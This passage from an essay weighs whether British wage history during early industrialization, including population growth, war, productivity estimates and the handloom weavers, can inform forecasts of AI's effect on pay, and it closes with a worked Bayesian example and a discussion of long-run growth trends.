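If each of the first three steps is 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true is about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Pay under AI could still stall for reasons unrelated to Britain.

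The first step is sound for the years before 1810, when every main series shows little change in real wages. From 1810 to 1840 it holds only weakly on the pessimists' series and fails on Clark's. A writer who predicts that owners of capital will take the gains must start instead from a fall in labour's share of income, for which the evidence is poorer.

### Population, war and harvests

Population growth is the strongest alternative to technology as an explanation. From 1770, Britain's population grew faster than the earlier economy could have sustained without a fall in wages, and by 1820 it was about 35 per cent larger than it would have been at the sustainable rate. Crafts combined this figure with an estimate that each additional 1 per cent of population lowers wages by about 0.7 per cent, and arrived at a fall of about 25 per cent.

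He seems to have multiplied 35 by 0.7. Compounding the effect is more accurate for a change this large, and gives 1.35^−0.7 = 0.81, or a fall of 19 per cent. On either figure, wages should have dropped steeply, but they rose by about 12 per cent. Better technology is a likely reason they did not fall. If so, machines were raising wages while population growth was pushing them down, and the second step of the pessimistic argument is wrong about the direction of technology's effect.

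This calculation has its own weaknesses. The estimated effect of population comes from an economy with few machines. Industrial jobs may also have allowed some couples to marry earlier and have more children, in which case technology held wages down indirectly, although Crafts and Mills attributed the sudden increases in population growth to causes outside the economy. A pessimist could also argue that AI systems able to do people's work are more like a surge in workers than like spinning machines. That argument is reasonable, but its precedent is British population growth rather than mechanization.

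War is easier to test as an explanation, because it ended in 1815. If it had been the main thing holding wages down, they should have recovered in peacetime. In Clark's series they did, rising by 9 per cent from the first decade of the century to the 1810s and by another 12 per cent in the 1820s. In Allen's series, as Crafts averages it, they rose by only about 2 per cent in each of the two decades after 1810. War is therefore a good explanation only if Clark's figures are right rather than Allen's.

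The Economist also blamed tariffs on imported grain, which lasted until 1846 and could have kept food expensive long after the war ended. Bad harvests explain years such as 1800 and 1801, but they could explain a stall in real wages of several decades only if they had become much more frequent.

If machines held down average pay, pay should have grown most slowly when and where machines spread fastest. But real wages grew faster after 1830, when steam engines and power looms were spreading much more quickly, and northern building labourers gained far more than London's. A defender of the second step can reply that machines destroy jobs first and raise pay later. But the early harm to the national average would then have to come from the few trades that had already mechanized, and even the handloom weavers were only about 4 per cent of the workforce. Machines did ruin some trades, but population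 growth is the better-supported explanation for the slow growth of average pay.

### How slowly productivity grew

The third step requires AI to resemble British mechanization, and the biggest difference may be speed. Crafts measured technical progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of additional labour, capital and land. For 1800 to 1830, in per cent a year, his figures give

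1.6 − (0.6 × 1.3 + 0.25 × 1.7 + 0.15 × 0.1) = 0.38

The first number is the growth of output. Each product multiplies an input's approximate share of national income by that input's growth rate. TFP grew by 0.32 per cent a year before 1800 and by 0.64 per cent a year after 1830.

TFP growth limits how fast an economy can raise its average payment per unit of labour, capital and land. If profit rates and rents had not risen at all between 1800 and 1830, wages could have grown by 0.38 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.63 per cent a year. The product wage actually grew by 0.59 per cent. Productivity gains were too small for employers to have withheld much from workers. When Crafts calculated TFP growth from the growth of wages, profits and rents, he got 0.54 per cent instead of 0.38. The two methods should agree, so the data are imperfect, but both results are low.

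Steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, partly because early low-pressure engines burned a lot of coal. Income from steam engines was about 0.4 per cent of national income in 1830. Factories, railways and ships did not generally adopt high-pressure engines until the second half of the century.

Output per worker grew by 0.31 per cent a year in those decades, which adds up to about 10 per cent over thirty years. At 2.5 per cent a year, the rate of growth per person above which The Economist would start to suspect an AI boom, it would more than double. Britain before 1830 is evidence of what happens to wages when productivity rises by about a tenth in a generation, and it may not be evidence about fast automation at all. Crafts told economists who wanted a historical example of fast automation to look elsewhere.

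Automation was fast within the cotton industry, however. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, cotton grew from about 1 per cent of Britain's GDP in the early 1780s to at least 7 per cent by 1813. The experience of hand-spinners and weavers is therefore useful evidence of what rapid mechanization does to a trade when most other work is changing slowly.

AI might affect many trades at once. Renmin University economist Qi Hao calls it a "decision machine" because it can take over some of the judgement that earlier machines left to people. He argues that rich Western countries are especially exposed because, after forty years of losing manufacturing, many of their jobs are in design, research, management and planning. In Britain, the mechanizing industries employed only a small minority of workers even in 1851. If Qi is right, people who lose work to AI would have fewer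 unaffected occupations to move into than the weavers had, and the average British real wage would understate the harm.

### Votes, unions and machines that need workers

The MIT initiative blames the weavers' losses partly on their lack of votes and bargaining rights. Workers in today's democracies have both, as well as welfare states.

These differences make Britain a worse guide, but they do not show which way to adjust the forecast. Unions can win higher pay, which gives employers more reason to automate. Voters can demand a share of the gains, or they can block the technology, as Frey feared. Taxes and benefits can protect household incomes without raising wages, so pay could stall as forecast while living standards rose. Forecasters should therefore specify whether they mean pay or income.

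How machines and workers combine may matter more than any of these institutions. In Allen's 2009 model, machines were of little use without workers, so as capital accumulated, labour eventually became scarce and wages rose. Li Jia and Zhang Dandan argue in Caixin that AI could break this link, because more computing power can directly expand the range of tasks that machines do alone.

Whether more capital raises or lowers capital's income relative to labour's depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. At Allen's value of 0.2, additional capital sharply reduces capital's relative income. At a hypothetical value of 2, a 1 per cent increase in capital per worker would raise it by about half of 1 per cent. Wages could still rise then, as long as machines needed some human help. But if AI could do an entire job, no employer would pay a person more than the price of having AI do the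 same work, and that price could keep falling.

Li and Zhang also doubt that the period described in the first half of Allen's account would last as long today. Caixin's final instalment suggests that a shortage of capital need not last for decades, because modern financial markets can raise money for investment much faster than British mill owners could save it. But the second instalment suggests that the shortage could persist in a new form, partly because the equipment loses its value quickly and a few companies own much of it.

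### The optimistic argument

Optimists about AI make a similar argument from history:

1. No earlier technology reduced the demand for labour for long.
2. New work and higher spending made up for the jobs that machines destroyed.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that mattered.
4. Jobs and pay will therefore hold up, or soon recover.

In August 2026 the blog post *Should We Fear an AI Induced Jobs Apocalypse* supported this view by quoting The Economist's claim that technological progress had never hurt "the overall demand for human labour" in modern history. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic* that Bank of America had reached a similar conclusion from the finding that 60 per cent of today's jobs did not exist in 1940.

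The first step is reasonable if it refers to the number of people in work, but higher employment does not mean that workers gained. British employment more than doubled between 1760 and 1860, yet real wages barely rose for much of that time on the pessimists' series. The bank's figure has the same limitation. It shows that new occupations appear, but not what they pay or whether the people who lost the old ones ever got them, and some people who lost jobs in 1950 may have died before the new occupations of the 1990s existed.

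Optimists also have to show that technology caused the recovery in British wages. Wages grew faster from the 1840s, but Parliament repealed the grain tariffs in 1846, and Feinstein thought labour became scarcer from the mid-1850s. Anyone who cites war and population growth as reasons not to blame machines for the earlier stall should also accept that cheaper food and scarcer labour may explain some of the recovery.

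The optimists' own explanation of the record weakens their third step. The Economist argued that technology had never caused lasting mass unemployment because it had always spread slowly. It cited the economist Robert Gordon's finding that, since 1300, income per person in the world's leading economy had never grown by more than about 2.5 per cent a year. If slow adoption protected workers, the record is little reassurance about a technology that spreads quickly. The Economist accepted that further advances in AI could make its evidence obsolete.

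Fortune illustrated the bank's figure with a photograph of a farmer ploughing behind a horse, and asked in the caption whether work would end up like the farmer's job or like the horse. Farm workers who lost their jobs to tractors could move to work that machines could not do, but the horses had almost no other work to go to. Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree mainly about whether people can keep finding work that machines cannot do, and British wage data cannot settle that question.

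The best historical evidence for the optimists comes from the mid-twentieth-century United States. Output per person grew by 2.5 per cent a year, and workers at times moved between industries or occupations at more than twice today's rate. The Economist notes that many people remember the period for its rising wages. The period is a much better test of rapid change than Britain in 1820, although American unions were unusually strong then.

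Evidence about AI itself was still thin in 2026. In July, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who saw no significant effect on the American labour market. In April, the economist Alex Tabarrok said in Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026) that "the only thing AI has done is increase the number of jobs". Both were describing the first years of a technology that was still improving quickly. Lancashire's handloom weavers were also prosperous in 1800, before their wages fell.

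### A forecast with invented numbers

To see how much the British evidence could change a forecast, suppose a forecaster starts with a prior of 30 per cent. This is the probability, before considering Britain, that AI will cause a long wage stall.

The forecaster then has to decide how closely the two cases are connected. If AI is going to cause a wage stall, labour-saving technology probably tends to hold down pay, which makes it more likely that British machines did so too. Suppose the chance that technology caused a wage stall in Britain is 60 per cent if AI is going to cause one and 40 per cent if it is not.

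If historians proved that technology had caused a British stall, Bayes' rule would raise the forecast to

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 ÷ 0.46 = 39 per cent

If they proved that it had not, the forecast would fall to

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.12 ÷ 0.54 = 22 per cent

A forecaster who thinks the British stall is as likely as not should average the two results, which gives 31 per cent. All the evidence from Britain has then moved the forecast by only one percentage point, because it has raised the chance of a British stall only from the 46 per cent implied by the starting assumptions to 50 per cent.

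The table repeats the calculation for other degrees of confidence about Britain. The last column assumes a much closer connection between the two cases, with chances of 80 and 20 per cent instead of 60 and 40.

| Chance that technology caused a British stall | AI forecast, weak connection (60/40) | AI forecast, close connection (80/20) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39% | 63% |
| 75% | 35% | 50% |
| 50% | 31% | 36% |
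| 25% | 26% | 23% |
| 0% | 22% | 10% |

Someone persuaded by the evidence on population might choose 25 per cent, which gives a forecast of 26 per cent with the weak connection. Better wage series and better evidence about causes can change which row of the table a forecaster uses, but only evidence that AI works like the British machines can justify using the last column. With the weak connection, completely resolving the British dispute would change an undecided forecaster's estimate by at most eight or nine percentage points.

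### Ancient data and explosive growth

Forecasters have used even weaker historical data to predict much larger changes. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that for most of history the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the world economy. If that trend continued, growth would become infinite in the early twenty-first century. Some people who expect AI to cause explosive growth cite the trend as evidence that a further acceleration would have precedents.

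In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel judged most of the pre-modern growth figures behind this claim "extremely unreliable". As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel accepted that growth had sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thought that a single transition explained the evidence at least as well as a trend thousands of years long.

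British wage historians have far better sources than historians of ancient output, including thousands of recorded payments. But forecasts based on either kind of data can rely on figures that look solid in a dataset and have little evidence behind them, as with Bowley's farm wages for the French wars. Better figures for ancient output could show whether Kremer's trend existed, whereas even a perfect series of British wages would leave a forecaster with one case and several possible causes.

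The replies to Garfinkel apply to Britain too. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to rely on, but wrote that removing them "mostly pushes us back towards our prior". Doubt about Britain as a reference class likewise returns the invented forecast to about 30 per cent, but does not support the opposite prediction, that wages will do well.

In his reply, David Roodman defended using long-run trends as a check on experts who know a single case too well. He had built a model of accelerating growth for the foundation Open Philanthropy. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, world output in 1820 was surprisingly high relative to the model's predictions. He therefore accepted that growth might speed up in sudden episodes instead of smoothly, but pointed out that this does not rule out another episode. Holden Karnofsky, who had used the long-run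 trend in his own argument about AI, wrote in *A note on historical economic growth* that his best guess was still that the data fitted the trend reasonably well, though ambiguously.

In describing his model, Roodman also recalls how badly such a trend can mislead. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a curve of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They evidently meant the date as a joke, and it has now passed.

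### Single cases, wider classes and mechanisms

A single case can disprove a universal claim. Britain before 1810 is a counterexample, even on Clark's figures, to the claim that better technology always raises pay within a generation. It remains one even if war or population growth was to blame, because technology improved and pay still did not rise. The weavers disprove the stronger claim that workers in a mechanizing industry always share in its success. Neither example shows how often such things happen, so neither can support a forecast of what AI will probably do to pay.

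The reference class could also include other technologies that changed work, such as electrification, tractors, computers and industrial robots, and the several countries that have industrialized since Britain. Kahneman and Tversky suggested making dissimilar cases comparable by changing the quantity being predicted. For example, development projects differ greatly in cost, but forecasters can compare the percentages by which they went over budget. For wages, the equivalent might be the ratio of the wage index to the output index, which is about 0.88 for Britain from 1780 to 1840 on Crafts's figures.

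Twenty or thirty such ratios would make a reference class of the size Flyvbjerg recommends. They would not be independent tests, since the same computers spread through many countries at once and each ratio would depend on the price index used. The results would probably also be mixed. The MIT initiative says that automation since 1980 has lowered the real wages of the workers it affected, while mid-century America had rapid change and rising pay.

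A reference class of mixed cases may be less persuasive than one striking story, even if it is better evidence. Kahneman and Tversky found that people were much more confident predicting a student's class standing from a single B than from an A and a C, although their predictions were essentially the same. Engels' pause may persuade people for a similar reason, since it is a single case with a clear story.

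Economists can also use the British case to find mechanisms to look for in AI, even if Britain's averages are no guide to the future. They can check directly whether AI is creating new tasks or new demand in related industries, and whether workers have enough power to claim part of the gain, which are the MIT initiative's conditions for higher pay. They can also check whether a shortage of chips and electricity is raising the return on capital, as Allen's model would predict.

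The number of weavers kept growing while their pay fell, which suggests a more specific test. An economist studying translators or junior programmers could compare changes in pay with the number of people still training for the occupation, and track where those who leave it go. If people keep entering it while pay falls and few can move to better work, the occupation is in the position that cotton weaving was in by 1820, whatever is happening to the national average.
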